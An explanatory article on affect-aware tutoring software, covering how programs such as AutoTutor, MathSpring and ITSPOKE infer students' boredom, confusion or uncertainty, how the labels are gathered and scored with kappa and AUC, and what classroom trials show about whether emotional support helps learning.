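# Emotion Inference by AI Tutors and the Limits of Affect-Aware Teaching

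## What it means for a tutor to infer a student's emotions

An affect-aware tutor is teaching software that estimates what a student is feeling and adapts to that estimate. "Affect" is the research term for feelings and moods, and in work on tutoring it mostly means boredom, confusion, frustration, engagement and anxiety. Many researchers prefer it to "emotion" because they disagree about whether confusion is an emotion. The wider field dates from 1995, when Rosalind Picard's MIT Media Laboratory technical report *Affective Computing* named it and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". One of the report's examples was a computer piano teacher that would slow down when it detected frustration along with many wrong notes.

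Suppose a fourteen-year-old is working on the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She multiplies the x by 3, forgets to multiply the 4, and gets x = 9. The program marks this wrong. She types 9 again, then does nothing for forty seconds.

A human tutor sitting beside the student would see the working and spot the forgotten 4. The tutor would also see her frown, might remember that she solved ten of these last week, and could ask what was wrong. Tutors who cannot see the student still notice a good deal. Porayska-Pomsta, Mavrikis and colleagues, in *Knowledge Elicitation Methods for Affect Modelling in Education*, describe a study in which tutors taught through a chat window and reported, while teaching, what they thought the student was feeling. Such tutors judge by how long an answer takes, by unfinished sentences, and by question marks at the end of statements. Some expected the student's confidence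 to drop merely because they had just set a hard problem.

A camera above the screen would record the student's brow, eyes and head angle, but a furrowed brow can accompany either confusion or hard thinking. The click log would show two identical wrong answers and a forty-second gap, which could also mean she had picked up her phone. A chatbot would have only what she types. A message like "i did that and its still wrong??" would provide some evidence of how she feels, but if she typed nothing there would be very little. None of these sources, nor a human tutor, has direct access to her feelings.

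### From signal to response

The program follows the same steps whatever instrument it uses. A sensor or log records a signal. A model turns the signal into a label, such as "frustrated, probability 0.7". A rule turns the label into a decision, such as offering a hint now instead of waiting for the student to ask. The program's response then changes how the student feels and what she does next, so it partly shapes the next signal. Strictly speaking, emotion inference is only the step from signal to label. Each step can fail while the others work, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next.

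A tutor may never receive a signal of what a student feels. A camera loses sight of a student's face when the student turns to talk to a neighbour. Students also hide their emotions. Anindho and Blanchard (2026) point out in *Identifying and Modeling Epistemic Emotions in Collaborative Problem-Solving* that learners in a group may mask confusion to look competent in front of the others. If the confusion leaves no trace on the face, a better face model will not detect it.

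The emotion a tutor infers may be wrong. In *I Feel Your Pain*, a review of teaching strategies that respond to affect, D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial of UNC-ITSpoke, a physics tutor that students talk to aloud. The software analysed the sound and wording of each answer for uncertainty, and gave extra explanation when a student was right but unsure. The experimenters randomly assigned 72 learners to this version, one that gave extra explanation at random moments, or one that ignored uncertainty. Learners with the adaptive version did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The biggest problem was detection errors, which reduced how often students got the extra help. Including a version with random explanations makes it possible to tell whether a gain came from detecting uncertainty or just from more teaching.

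A tutor that correctly identifies a student's emotion can still respond badly, because the same emotion can have different causes. A student may be bored because the exercise is too easy, because it is far too hard, or because she sees no point in it. Telling her that algebra is useful addresses only the last of these causes. D'Mello and colleagues cite an experiment in which students with low competence valued maths less after researchers told them it was relevant to their lives, apparently because they found the message threatening.

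A sensible response can suit some students and not others. GazeTutor, a biology tutor with an eye tracker, told learners to pay attention when their gaze wandered, then repeated what they had missed. In a trial with 48 learners, their eyes went back to the screen, and they scored higher on deep-reasoning questions when the tutor responded this way. But learners with high scholastic aptitude got most of the benefit, and those with low aptitude learned somewhat less than they did without these responses.

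### The states, and why they might matter for learning

Much of the research on emotions at school relies on control-value theory. Pekrun's *Control-Value Theory* (2024) traces a student's emotions to how far she feels able to do the task or bring about the result (control) and how much it matters to her (value). She enjoys work when she feels able and interested, and gets angry when she cannot manage an obstacle in something she cares about. Boredom comes from a lack of value, and can occur when the work is too easy or too hard. Anxiety comes from a possible failure that matters. Pekrun models its strength as the product of how likely the failure seems and how bad it would be, so a student who is certain she will pass, or who does not care, feels none. Once failure looks certain, anxiety gives way to hopelessness. Pekrun originally expected anger to rise with control, but Pekrun and colleagues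 reversed the claim after repeated studies found the opposite.

This is difficult for a tutoring program because control and value are judgements in the student's head, and the signals it detects are only distant effects of them. A student could give up on a problem out of boredom, anger or hopelessness, and each calls for different help. An emotion label from one subject is also a poor guide to another. Pekrun reports that the correlation between students' anxiety in maths and their anxiety in language classes is close to zero, increasingly so as they get older.

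Emotions probably affect learning as well as accompany it. Frenzel and Goetz (2026), in *Learning and emotions*, summarise several meta-analyses in which pleasant emotions are associated with better results and unpleasant ones with worse. In studies that follow students over time, emotions and results influence each other. The influence of emotions on learning is likely to be indirect. Anxiety, for instance, fills working memory with thoughts of failing, though it can also push a student to put in more effort. The influence of results on emotions deserves as much attention from anyone designing a tutor, because if failure makes a student miserable, cheering her up may not achieve much unless the tutor also teaches her the material.

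Confusion is the state that a tutor is most likely to be mistaken in trying to remove. D'Mello and colleagues describe two experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, in which two animated characters discussed flawed scientific studies and sometimes contradicted each other. Learners scored substantially higher on later tests when the contradictions had confused them; otherwise, the contradictions made no difference. Anindho and Blanchard, summarising the same line of research, note that prolonged, unresolved confusion does harm. Detecting confusion is therefore not enough to decide whether the program should step in, and how long the confusion has lasted may matter more than whether it is present.

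### Where the labels come from

A model learns to label emotions from examples that people have already labelled. Researchers call these labels the ground truth and get them in three main ways.

One way to find out what a student feels is to ask her. The strong argument for self-report is that only she has direct access to the feeling. But two students can mean different things by "frustrated", children under about eight have a crude vocabulary for emotions, and a student may not want to tell a researcher that the researcher's software is dull. Asking can also change the student's emotional state or break her concentration, although people seem to tolerate it fairly well. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues cite a study that interrupted 166 people every two minutes while they spent twelve minutes writing an essay, and 65% of them said this was not frustrating at all. Asking afterwards, with a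 video to help the student remember, avoids the interruption, but in one project students were so uncomfortable labelling recordings of themselves that the researchers dropped the procedure.

Another way is to send trained observers into the classroom. In the most widely used scheme, BROMP (the Baker Rodrigo Ocumpaugh Monitoring Protocol), an observer looks at one student at a time, in a fixed order, for up to twenty seconds, and records the first state they see. Observers apply the same definitions to everyone, and have no reason to favor the software if they do not know what the study is testing. They miss emotions that do not show, so a bored student who keeps working looks engaged. Observers from a different cultural background than the students sometimes agree poorly with local observers, as happened with visiting observers in both the United States and the Philippines.

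The third way is to use posed examples. A researcher asks an actor or volunteer to look angry or confused and photographs the result. This is cheap and gives clear labels, but each label records the emotion the researcher asked for, which the person may not have felt. Posed expressions also tend to be stronger and clearer than a student's expressions during algebra, and psychologists dispute how reliably even spontaneous expressions reveal emotions.

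*Says Who?*, by Zambrano, Nasiar and colleagues, shows how much the choice between observers' labels and students' own reports matters. The study collected both from the same 124 middle-school students as they played Crystal Island, a science mystery game. BROMP observers coded over 80% of their observations as engaged concentration and only around 5% as boredom. When a game character texted the students to ask how they were feeling, 28.9% of their reports were "focused" and 31.7% "bored". Part of the gap arises because the game mostly asked at particular milestones, while the observers sampled throughout the lesson. The researchers then trained one set of detectors on each kind of label and ran both over the same 15,964 twenty-second clips of play. The two boredom detectors barely agreed, with a correlation of 0.09. The self-report boredom detector correlated more strongly with the observer-based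 detector for confusion (0.17).

Zambrano and colleagues think the two sets may capture different parts of the experience, and their results give this some support. Students whom the observer-based detector rated as more bored learned less from the game. Boredom as measured by the self-report detector had a weaker and statistically uncertain link with learning, but it was associated with low confidence in science. A company that advertises a "boredom detector" is using one of these two measures, possibly without knowing which.

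### Measuring agreement: kappa and AUC

Researchers need a way to express how well two sets of labels match, whether they come from two observers or from an observer and a program. Raw percentage agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two judges each watch the same 100 clips and mark every clip as "bored" or "not bored":

| | Judge B: bored | Judge B: not bored | Total |
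|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: bored | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge A: not bored | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 80 clips out of 100, which sounds good. But each judge says "bored" 20% of the time, so if they were labelling at random at those rates they would both say "bored" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of clips and both say "not bored" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. That is 68% agreement from chance alone. Cohen's kappa subtracts it and asks how much of the remaining room the judges have filled:

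κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agree perfectly. If Judge A had marked every clip "not bored", the two judges would still agree on 80% of clips, but kappa would be 0. To earn a BROMP certificate, an observer must reach a kappa above 0.6 with the trainer.

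AUC ("area under the curve") suits programs that output a score instead of a yes or no. It is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a random clip labeled bored in the ground truth than to a random clip labeled not bored, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike kappa, AUC does not depend on how common boredom is (the base rate) or on the score the designer requires before the program acts.

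AUC and kappa can therefore give quite different impressions of the same detector. In the Crystal Island study, the detectors trained on observers' labels had AUCs that looked respectable, between 0.67 and 0.80, but low kappas, between 0.11 and 0.20. When the researchers discarded some observations so that each state was as common as in the self-reports, the kappas rose to between 0.19 and 0.47, while the AUCs changed little (0.60 to 0.84). Anyone comparing detectors therefore needs to know how common each state was in the data, as well as the scores.

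Neither number measures whether the labels are correct. Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues warn that several judges can agree closely and still all be wrong, or be using a poor set of categories. A program that matched an observer perfectly would also repeat the observer's mistakes, including every time the observer mistook quiet boredom for concentration.

### The case for inference and the case against it

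People who build these systems usually start from what good human teachers do. Picard wrote that the best teachers know that frustration usually comes before quitting, and know how to redirect a pupil at that point. A program that only tracks right and wrong answers may detect the problem too late. Struggling students often do not ask for help, and a teacher with thirty students cannot watch every face. Supporters concede that the software will make mistakes, but people do too. D'Mello and colleagues note that humans are not very good at reading one another's feelings and overestimate their ability to do so. They also suggest that tutoring software may have stopped improving partly because its designers modelled what students know and largely ignored how they feel.

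Opponents object first to the errors. D'Mello and colleagues call affect detection "inherently imperfect" and doubt that this will ever change, even though they favour the technology. A human tutor who guesses wrong can ask, apologise and forget about it, but a faulty detector repeats the same kind of mistake with similar students and may leave a record. Opponents also object to surveillance. To catch the one student who is hiding her confusion, a program has to monitor every student constantly, in a place the law generally requires them to attend. Supporters cite her silence as the reason for inference, but she may be silent on purpose, and her silence could equally be a reason to leave her alone or to ask her. Asking is a real alternative, because in two of the studies that D'Mello and colleagues review, the program gave sympathetic replies based on students' own reports, without automatic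 detection.

The remaining objection is that emotion estimates can be used to manipulate students, and more accurate estimates make this worse. A tutor can use an estimate that a student is discouraged to time a helpful hint, but the company behind it can as easily use the same estimate to time a notification that keeps her on the app or an offer to sell her parents the premium version. In response to worries of this kind, the European Union now bans most systems that infer students' emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices.

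## AutoTutor, a tutor that read dialogue, posture and face

In the 2000s, researchers at the University of Memphis and Picard's group at the MIT Media Laboratory set out to make AutoTutor, an existing tutoring program, respond to students' emotions. D'Mello, Jackson and colleagues (2008), a team from both institutions, described a design that would use the conversation and the student's posture and face as evidence of emotion. The finished version was Affective AutoTutor. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser (2011), in *A Motivationally Supportive Affect-Sensitive AutoTutor*, call it the first affect-aware tutor to produce deeper learning of difficult technical material than a version without the emotional features.

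The original AutoTutor taught college students physics, computer literacy and critical thinking by typed conversation. It opened with a hard question, such as how a computer loads its operating system at startup. A full answer took three to seven sentences, but students usually typed between one word and two sentences. The program compared this with a script of expected answers and tried to draw out the rest by asking "What else?", giving a hint, or prompting for a missing word. One question could take 30 to 200 turns. The program was built long before large language models and relied on pattern matching and statistical measures of similarity between texts. Across more than a dozen experiments, students gained on average 0.8 standard deviations, so Affective AutoTutor had to improve on a tutor that already taught well.

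### Choosing which emotions to detect

The Memphis researchers first studied what students felt while using AutoTutor. For *Affect and Learning* (Craig, Graesser and colleagues, 2004), five trained observers watched 34 students learn introductory computer literacy with the program and recorded boredom, confusion, frustration, "flow" (absorption in the task), "eureka" moments, or a neutral state. Students who were more often confused or in flow learned more, and those who were more often bored learned less.

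The result for confusion was the surprising one, and it shaped much of the later work. It is weak evidence on its own, because with 34 students a correlation can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction. It also doesn't show that confusion causes learning, since thinking hard about a question may both confuse students and help them learn more.

Four more small studies followed. Across all five, students were in flow for an average of 24% of the observations, neutral for 19%, bored for 18%, confused for 17% and frustrated for 13%. Delight and surprise were rare. Most emotion research until then had focused on six "basic" emotions such as anger, fear and disgust, but other studies had found that people seldom feel these while studying, apart from happiness in some settings. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser therefore had the tutor respond to boredom, confusion and frustration, the common unpleasant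 states.

### How well people agreed on the labels

Building a detector for these states required labelled examples. Graesser, McDaniel and colleagues (2006), in *Detection of Emotions during Learning with AutoTutor*, collected them from 28 undergraduates, who each used the tutor for 32 minutes while a camera recorded their face. Straight afterwards, each student watched the recording of their own face and screen, which stopped every 20 seconds so they could pick one of seven labels. Students could also stop it themselves whenever they noticed an emotion. A week later, they labelled another student's session in the same way. Two research assistants, trained by the team to code facial muscle movements and recognise features of tutoring dialogue, judged every session.

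That gave four sets of labels for each session, and six pairs to compare. The figures are Cohen's kappa:

| Pair of judges | All moments | Every 20 seconds | Moments the judges chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner and peer | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Learner and trained judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Learner and trained judge 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Peer and trained judge 1 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
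| Peer and trained judge 2 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| The two trained judges | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

Graesser and colleagues concluded that students are poor judges of one another's emotions, which they saw as a possible drawback of peer tutoring. Trained judges matched the learners' own labels better than peers did, but their agreement with the learners was still close to chance, at about 0.15 compared with 0.08 for peers. The trained judges agreed far more with each other than with the learners, possibly because they had received the same training.

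Agreement was much higher at moments the judges chose themselves, and the two trained judges reached 0.71. But there were only 78 to 180 of these moments for each pair of judges, compared with roughly 2,500 regular stops. The most common label at the regular stops was neutral (37%), followed by confusion, flow and boredom. At the chosen moments it was confusion (38%), followed by delight and frustration. People can agree on an emotion when it is obvious, but a tutor that runs continuously has to work mostly during periods when they can't agree.

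Graesser and colleagues said they did not know whether to treat the learner's or the expert's judgment as correct, and suggested combining the two. Nearly two decades later, Zambrano and colleagues encountered the same problem with Crystal Island.

### How the detector worked

The dialogue channel used the conversation log, including how good the student's last answer was, whether the tutor had just given positive or negative feedback, and how direct the tutor had been (a hint is less direct than stating the answer). For posture, the researchers used pressure sensors on the seat and back of the chair to measure the average pressure and the size and direction of any changes. The third channel was facial movement, which people coded by hand from video in the early studies and the finished tutor processed automatically.

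Classifiers trained on the dialogue log alone picked the right one of five emotional states up to 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they had to tell a single state from neutral, their best accuracy ranged from 68% for confusion to 78% for frustration, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifiers agreed with human labels about as well as the untrained judges did, and less well than the trained judges.

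Combining the channels helped less than one might expect. *Multimodal semi-automated affect detection* compared dialogue, posture and face in sessions from 28 AutoTutor learners. The face was the most informative channel at moments the judges chose themselves, and the dialogue was the most informative at regular 20-second stops. Combining the channels beat the best single one only at the regular stops, but it made accuracy more even across the emotions at both kinds of moment. The most useful single source for ordinary stretches of a lesson was therefore the dialogue log, which the tutor already kept and which required no camera or special chair.

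Affective AutoTutor combined the channels in four steps:

1. Each channel estimates how likely each emotion is.
2. The program weights each estimate by how accurate that channel was for that emotion in earlier tests, and adds up the results.
3. Each emotion then passes some of its score to related emotions, and reduces the scores of unrelated ones.
4. The emotion with the highest score wins, and the program attaches a level of confidence to it.

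A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the third step can matter. Suppose there are only two channels, and the only link is between confusion and frustration, each of which passes 0.2 of its score to the other:

| | Confusion | Frustration | Boredom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face: estimate × weight | 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.2 × 0.4 |
| Posture: estimate × weight | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.5 |
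| Sum | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| After the link | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The sensor evidence slightly favors boredom, but the program reports confusion because its designers assumed that confusion and frustration go together. That assumption may be reasonable, but a student or teacher who saw only the word "confused" would not know that it had determined the result.

The whole system was right about half the time when choosing between boredom, confusion, frustration and neutral, compared with 25% by chance. That corresponds to a kappa of (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33, close to the agreement between the two trained judges who supplied labels.

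### What the tutor did with the label

At each turn the program used five inputs: the emotion it had just detected, its confidence in that label, the previous emotion, the student's overall ability so far, and the quality of the latest answer. A set of rules turned these into a three-part reply.

The first part was feedback on the answer, on a five-point scale from positive to negative. The tutor, shown as an animated face, smiled and nodded at a good answer, and frowned slightly and shook its head at a bad one. Next, if the program had detected boredom, confusion or frustration, the tutor made a supportive remark with a matching expression and tone of voice. Then it moved the lesson on with a hint, a prompt or a statement.

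Suppose a student has done well overall but has just given a poor answer, and the program has classified her, with fairly high confidence, as bored now and frustrated before. The tutor might say "Maybe this topic is getting old" and offer to help her finish so they can try something new. It picked the remark at random from a list written for that situation. The remarks blamed the material or the tutor for the emotion, never the student. The tutor might tell a bored student "This stuff can be kind of dull sometimes", and tell a confused one that it does not always explain things clearly.

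The third part of the reply did not depend on emotion, so a confused student and a bored student who had typed the same answer would get the same kind of hint. D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser left changes to this for later versions, such as giving a frustrated student more direct corrections or a bored one a simulation or a game. The tutor they tested had a more sympathetic manner but taught the same way.

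### The trial

The experiment randomly assigned 84 learners to the supportive tutor or the regular one. Everyone took a test, had two 30-minute sessions on different topics in computer literacy, and took another test. The questions required reasoning and inference, so memorising facts would not have been enough. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved:

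proportional gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A student who went from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5. The researchers also split the learners at the median score on the first test into low-knowledge and high-knowledge halves.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low prior knowledge | No advantage for the supportive tutor | Supportive tutor better, by 0.71 standard deviations |
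| High prior knowledge | Supportive tutor worse | No advantage for the supportive tutor |

Low-knowledge learners who had the supportive tutor also did better on related topics that neither tutor had covered. D'Mello and colleagues also report that gains rose from the first session to the second with the supportive tutor but levelled off with the regular one.

D'Mello, Lehman and Graesser concluded that emotional support should come at the right time. In the first session the weaker students had not yet had a chance to struggle, so sympathy was premature. The stronger students never needed it and may have found it irritating. The researchers suggested starting weaker students with the regular tutor and adding support once problems appear. Their explanation is plausible, but they formed it after seeing the results, and the trial did not test that schedule.

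The headline effect calls for caution. Dividing 84 people by tutor and by prior knowledge leaves about 21 in each group, and with so few people, a measured difference of 0.71 is compatible with a true difference of roughly 0.1 to 1.3. It was also the best of four comparisons. The measure of learning is unstable for students who start with high scores. Falling from 80% to 70% counts as −0.5, while rising from 40% to 50% counts as only +0.17, so a few slips could make the stronger students' results look quite bad.

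A larger problem is that the trial could not show whether detecting emotions helped. The supportive tutor differed from the regular one in several ways, and some of these, such as smiling at good answers, depended on the quality of the answer, not the student's emotional state. A version that made its kind remarks at random moments, like the random version in the UNC-ITSpoke trial, would have helped settle the question. Since about half the detector's labels were wrong, it is quite possible that weaker students benefited from a friendlier tutor and that the sensors contributed little.

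The students' opinions of the tutors fit that possibility but do not confirm it. In a follow-up analysis that D'Mello and colleagues describe, students rated how closely the tutor resembled a human one. The ratings rose from the first session to the second, with a larger rise for the supportive tutor, and strongly predicted how much a student learned. But they also correlated with the quality of the tutor's feedback, which depended on how well the student was answering. Students who were doing well may therefore have thought better of the tutor, rather than learning more because it seemed human.

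### Should a tutor try to remove confusion?

Affective AutoTutor treated confusion as one of three negative states that called for a response, although the group's first study had linked it to learning. The usual explanation for that link is cognitive disequilibrium. A student meets a contradiction or an obstacle, finds that her understanding does not cover it, and has to think to restore equilibrium. Graesser and colleagues had already suggested in 2006 that a tutor might leave a confused student alone for a while and give an indirect hint only if she made no progress.

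Two later experiments, the ones with contradictory animated characters, tested the idea by confusing students on purpose. Students learned more if the contradictions confused them. One character played an expert on scientific method and the other a fellow student, and either or both could say something false. After each contradiction, the human student had to say what she thought. The researchers used both her answers and the feelings she reported to judge whether she was confused. Sometimes she then got a short text that could help her work out the truth.

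This is better evidence than the 2004 correlation because the researchers controlled who saw a contradiction, although they did not control who became confused by it. Students who noticed the two characters' disagreement were presumably paying more attention than those who didn't, and might have learned more for that reason. D'Mello and colleagues attribute the benefit to the effort of resolving confusion rather than to confusion itself, and distinguish "productive" from "hopeless" confusion. Confusion is productive only if it concerns the material, the student works on it and is able to resolve it, and help is available if she needs it.

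By this standard, Affective AutoTutor's replies to confusion were fairly harmless. Telling a student "Just keep going and I am sure you will get it" leaves the confusion in place and encourages her to work on it. But it is bad advice for a student who doesn't know enough to get further, and the emotion label does not distinguish her from one who is about to understand.

Timing might help tell them apart. In *Dynamics of Affective States during Complex Learning*, D'Mello and Graesser (2012) proposed that emotions during study follow a typical course. An engaged student meets an obstacle and becomes confused. If she resolves the confusion, she becomes engaged again, and if she stays stuck, she becomes frustrated. If the frustration lasts, she becomes bored and gives up. The model gave designers a good argument for detecting emotions, since a tutor that detected persistent confusion could intervene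 before the student became frustrated.

To test a model like this, researchers take a sequence of labels and ask whether one state follows another more often than chance would predict. The usual measure, L, has the same form as kappa:

L(A → B) = (P(B after A) − P(B)) / (1 − P(B))

Here P(B) is how common state B is overall, and P(B after A) is how often it comes next after A. A value of 0 is supposed to mean chance. But emotions tend to last, so most labels are followed by the same label again, and researchers often delete these repeats to concentrate on the changes. Deleting them alters what chance looks like. Suppose there are four equally common states in a random order. Without repeats, only three states can follow confusion, so frustration comes next a third of the time, although it makes up only a quarter of the labels:

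L = (1/3 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

A random sequence therefore gets a positive score for every possible change of state, and with enough data all of these scores will look statistically significant.

Karumbaiah, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *A Re-Analysis and Synthesis of Data on Affect Dynamics in Learning*, showed that several earlier studies had made this mistake. They corrected it and reanalysed ten existing data sets. The results did not match D'Mello and Graesser's model, and they suggested that future work pay more attention to cultural differences between groups of students. Confused students may still become frustrated and then bored, as most teachers have probably seen, but the sequence is not regular enough for a tutor to rely on.

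Inaccurate labels make such sequences even harder to study. If a student is engaged for two minutes and a judge wrongly marks a 20-second stretch in the middle as confused, the record shows two false changes of state. Deleting repeated labels removes most of the correct labels around the mistake but keeps both false changes. Because agreement among AutoTutor's judges was so low, much of the apparent movement between emotions could be labeling error.

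A tutor can still wait and then help a student who remains stuck. But whether she is stuck depends mainly on whether her answers are improving, and the original AutoTutor already measured that without a camera.

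## MathSpring and the trials of emotional support in tutoring software

MathSpring, a maths tutor for schools, also started with cameras and pressure-sensitive chairs, which its developers later dropped. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and several other universities began testing it in classrooms in 2004, under the name Wayang Outpost. They have tried several kinds of emotional support in it, and WestEd, a non-profit research organisation, has since tested the whole program against state exam results. MathSpring is therefore a good case for asking whether emotional support helps students learn or only improves their mood.

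Most of the problems come from old state exams, and students can ask for spoken hints, worked examples and videos. For each problem, the program records how long students usually take, how many wrong answers they give and how many hints they use. If a student guesses within three seconds and ignores the hints, the program treats this as a lack of effort. It gives her an easier problem, and an animated character encourages her to try harder. If she works slowly, makes mistakes and reads the hints, the program treats her as trying but finding the problem hard. These inferences are about effort, which is easier to see in a log than emotion is, since a bored student and an anxious one might both guess quickly.

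### Asking students how they feel

In the early sensor studies, high-school and university students used the program for four or five days with four sensors, including a face-reading camera and a seat cushion. To give the developers something to compare the signals with, the program asked a question such as "How frustrated do you feel right now?" about every five minutes, between problems, and students answered on a five-point scale. The sensors and the program's log together accounted for over 60% of the variation in the answers. The developers still replaced the sensors with detectors that use only the log, because each new classroom took as much equipment and preparation as the last.

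A detector trained on students' answers about their feelings can at best reproduce those answers, which the program could already get by asking. The detector could still help between questions, because a student can become frustrated and recover within five minutes, and asking more often would be a nuisance. But asking needs no camera and lets students decide what to reveal.

Asking students how they feel can also fail. In one MathSpring experiment, the program was supposed to suggest a visit to the "progress page" whenever a student reported boredom or a lack of excitement. The page lists each topic with an estimate of what the student has mastered and a plant that grows with the student's effort, and it lets the student choose what to do next. Students almost never said they were bored, so the program rarely made the suggestion and the experiment could not test it. They may have been interested,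 or unwilling to say they weren't. In Crystal Island, where a game character asked, students reported boredom far more often.

### Messages about effort and messages about feelings

MathSpring's animated characters, which the developers call learning companions, look like fellow students. Each sits at a desk and speaks at the start of a problem or after the student answers. Their roughly 50 messages draw on Carol Dweck's research on "growth mindset", the belief that intelligence grows with effort. A companion praises hard work even when the answer is wrong, and shows no excitement about a right answer that took no effort.

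The developers randomly gave more than 100 high-school students a version of the software with or without a companion. Low-achieving students with a companion reported positive feelings nearly twice as often as those without, but the companions had no direct effect on maths scores. The improvement in mood may be smaller than it looks, since students reported their feelings to a program that had just encouraged them.

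The effect on mood, whatever its size, did not depend on detecting emotions. Arroyo, Muldner and colleagues acknowledge in *Addressing Affective States with Empathy and Growth Mindset* that the companions had until then behaved the same way however a student felt. Another experiment, with 88 students, did produce a learning gain, but in that one the program showed a progress chart or a study tip after every sixth problem. Students who saw these gained nine percentage points from the first test to the second, while those who used the program without them did not improve. The charts and tips were based on students' records of work, not on estimates of their emotions.

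Arroyo and colleagues then tried making the companions respond to students' feelings. They asked 71 seventh-graders in California about their frustration and confidence roughly every five minutes, and randomly assigned them to one of three companions. One mostly told students whether they were right or wrong. Another added messages about effort. The third also sympathised when a student reported a bad feeling, for instance by saying that it sometimes got frustrated with maths problems too, and then explained that struggling is part of learning.

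Because of technical problems, only 37 students had complete data, too few to compare the three groups. The researchers instead correlated the number of messages of each kind with students' later scores, adjusting for earlier scores, time in the program and the total number of messages. Students who received more sympathetic messages did better in maths (a correlation of 0.34) and reported less anxiety (−0.43) and boredom (−0.48). Those who received more right-or-wrong messages did worse in maths and reported more anxiety and boredom.

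Arroyo and colleagues go well beyond their evidence when they conclude that empathy helps and that simply marking answers right or wrong does harm. Because the analysis holds the total number of messages fixed, a student with more sympathetic messages must have had fewer of the other kinds, so the two results partly overlap. The number of messages also depended on what the student did, since the companion commented after a right answer or a second mistake. And no group received sympathetic messages regardless of the feelings they reported, so the study cannot show whether asking about feelings made the tutor more effective.

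### A school year in Massachusetts

Mingyu Feng led WestEd's much larger trial with $3.3 million from the Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education. Feng and colleagues published the results in 2025. *An Efficacy Study of the MathSpring Personalized Learning System*, the institute's 2019 grant record, now summarises them.

Of the 80 fifth- and sixth-grade teachers WestEd recruited, 64 took part. The sample included low-performing schools and schools in poorer areas. Within each school, WestEd randomly assigned teachers to add MathSpring to their lessons for a full school year or to teach as usual, with any other software they already used. Teachers in the MathSpring group received training and a dashboard showing how their students were doing. According to WestEd's page of the same title, the program detected frustration, anxiety and boredom from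 students' performance and behaviour, and the companions responded.

MathSpring classes did not differ significantly from the others on the state maths exam, a separate test of readiness for the next year's maths, or a survey of students' attitudes and feelings towards maths. The researchers also compared students by earlier achievement and demographic background, and found no group that benefited more. So the companions' effect on mood in the early study did not carry over into how students felt about maths, although the survey would not have detected a drop in frustration that occurred only while students were using the program.

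The institute's summary gives no effect sizes, and a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a small benefit. A trial with 64 teachers would probably detect a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, on ordinary assumptions about how much classes differ, but could easily miss one of 0.1. WestEd had planned to include 80 teachers and about 4,000 students, according to its outline of the design, *Personalized Affective Math Learning Study (PALS)*. MathSpring cost an extra $48 per student, or $47,496 in total, which implies that about 1,000 students used it.

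Students also used the program very little, for a median of 150 minutes, or about four minutes a week over a school year. Individual totals ranged from 2 to 978 minutes. MathSpring's supporters can reasonably say that the trial tested only light use. After adjustment for earlier scores, classes with high usage outperformed the control group on the state exam, while those with medium or low usage did not. But classes were not assigned to high usage at random, and a teacher who gets students to log in every week may well run a better maths class in other ways.

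The choice of exam is a weaker explanation for MathSpring's result than it would be for most tutors, because so many of MathSpring's practice problems came from the same state exam. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, pooled 50 evaluations of tutoring software and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations, but the gain depended heavily on whether researchers used their own tests or standardised ones. It is also hard to attribute MathSpring's result to unsympathetic testers, because two of its developers, Ivon Arroyo and Beverly Woolf, were among the trial's lead investigators.

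The trial compared ordinary teaching with a package that combined emotional support with problems, hints, training and a dashboard, so it cannot show whether the emotional support contributed anything. It also gives no reason to expect better exam results at a school that buys MathSpring and uses it about this much.

### Extra help when a student sounds unsure

Some smaller trials come closer to separating the support from the decision about when to give it. The simplest approach is to leave that decision to a person. In *Student Uncertainty*, Forbes-Riley and Litman cite an experiment by Gregory Aist and colleagues (2002) in which people supplied the emotional encouragement for an automated reading tutor. Responding to students' emotions increased their persistence. But persistence is not the same as better reading, and the experiment does not show how well software would judge when to encourage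 students.

Heather Pon-Barry and colleagues (2006) used software to judge students' uncertainty in SCoT-DC, a spoken tutor that taught damage control on ships. The software treated "um", phrases like "I think" and long pauses as signs of uncertainty. If a student was right but sounded unsure, the tutor restated the answer in other words. If she was wrong and unsure, it reminded her of something they had already discussed. One version gave these responses only when it detected uncertainty, another gave them after every answer, and a third never gave them.

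The version that gave the extra help every time significantly improved learning, but the version that gave it only when it detected uncertainty did not. At face value, this means the help was useful and the detection wasn't. Forbes-Riley and Litman think the detector was too crude because it relied on only three kinds of cue. Students in that version also got less of the extra help, which may be enough to explain the result.

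Forbes-Riley and Litman removed the detector's errors by having a hidden person listen to each answer and judge whether the student was unsure. The tutor was ITSPOKE, an earlier version of the physics program UNC-ITSpoke. They divided 60 students into three groups. One group got extra teaching whenever they were right but unsure, one got it after a random 15% of their correct answers, and one got it only when they were wrong. All three groups learned, but the amount did not differ by group. The researchers suspected that the tutoring, a single problem lasting 20 to 25 minutes, had been too short.

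Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) later reported a better result, finding that responding to students' uncertainty, again with a person judging it, could significantly improve their performance. But in *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014) recall that only one of two ways of responding they had tried with a hidden person worked, and only for women.

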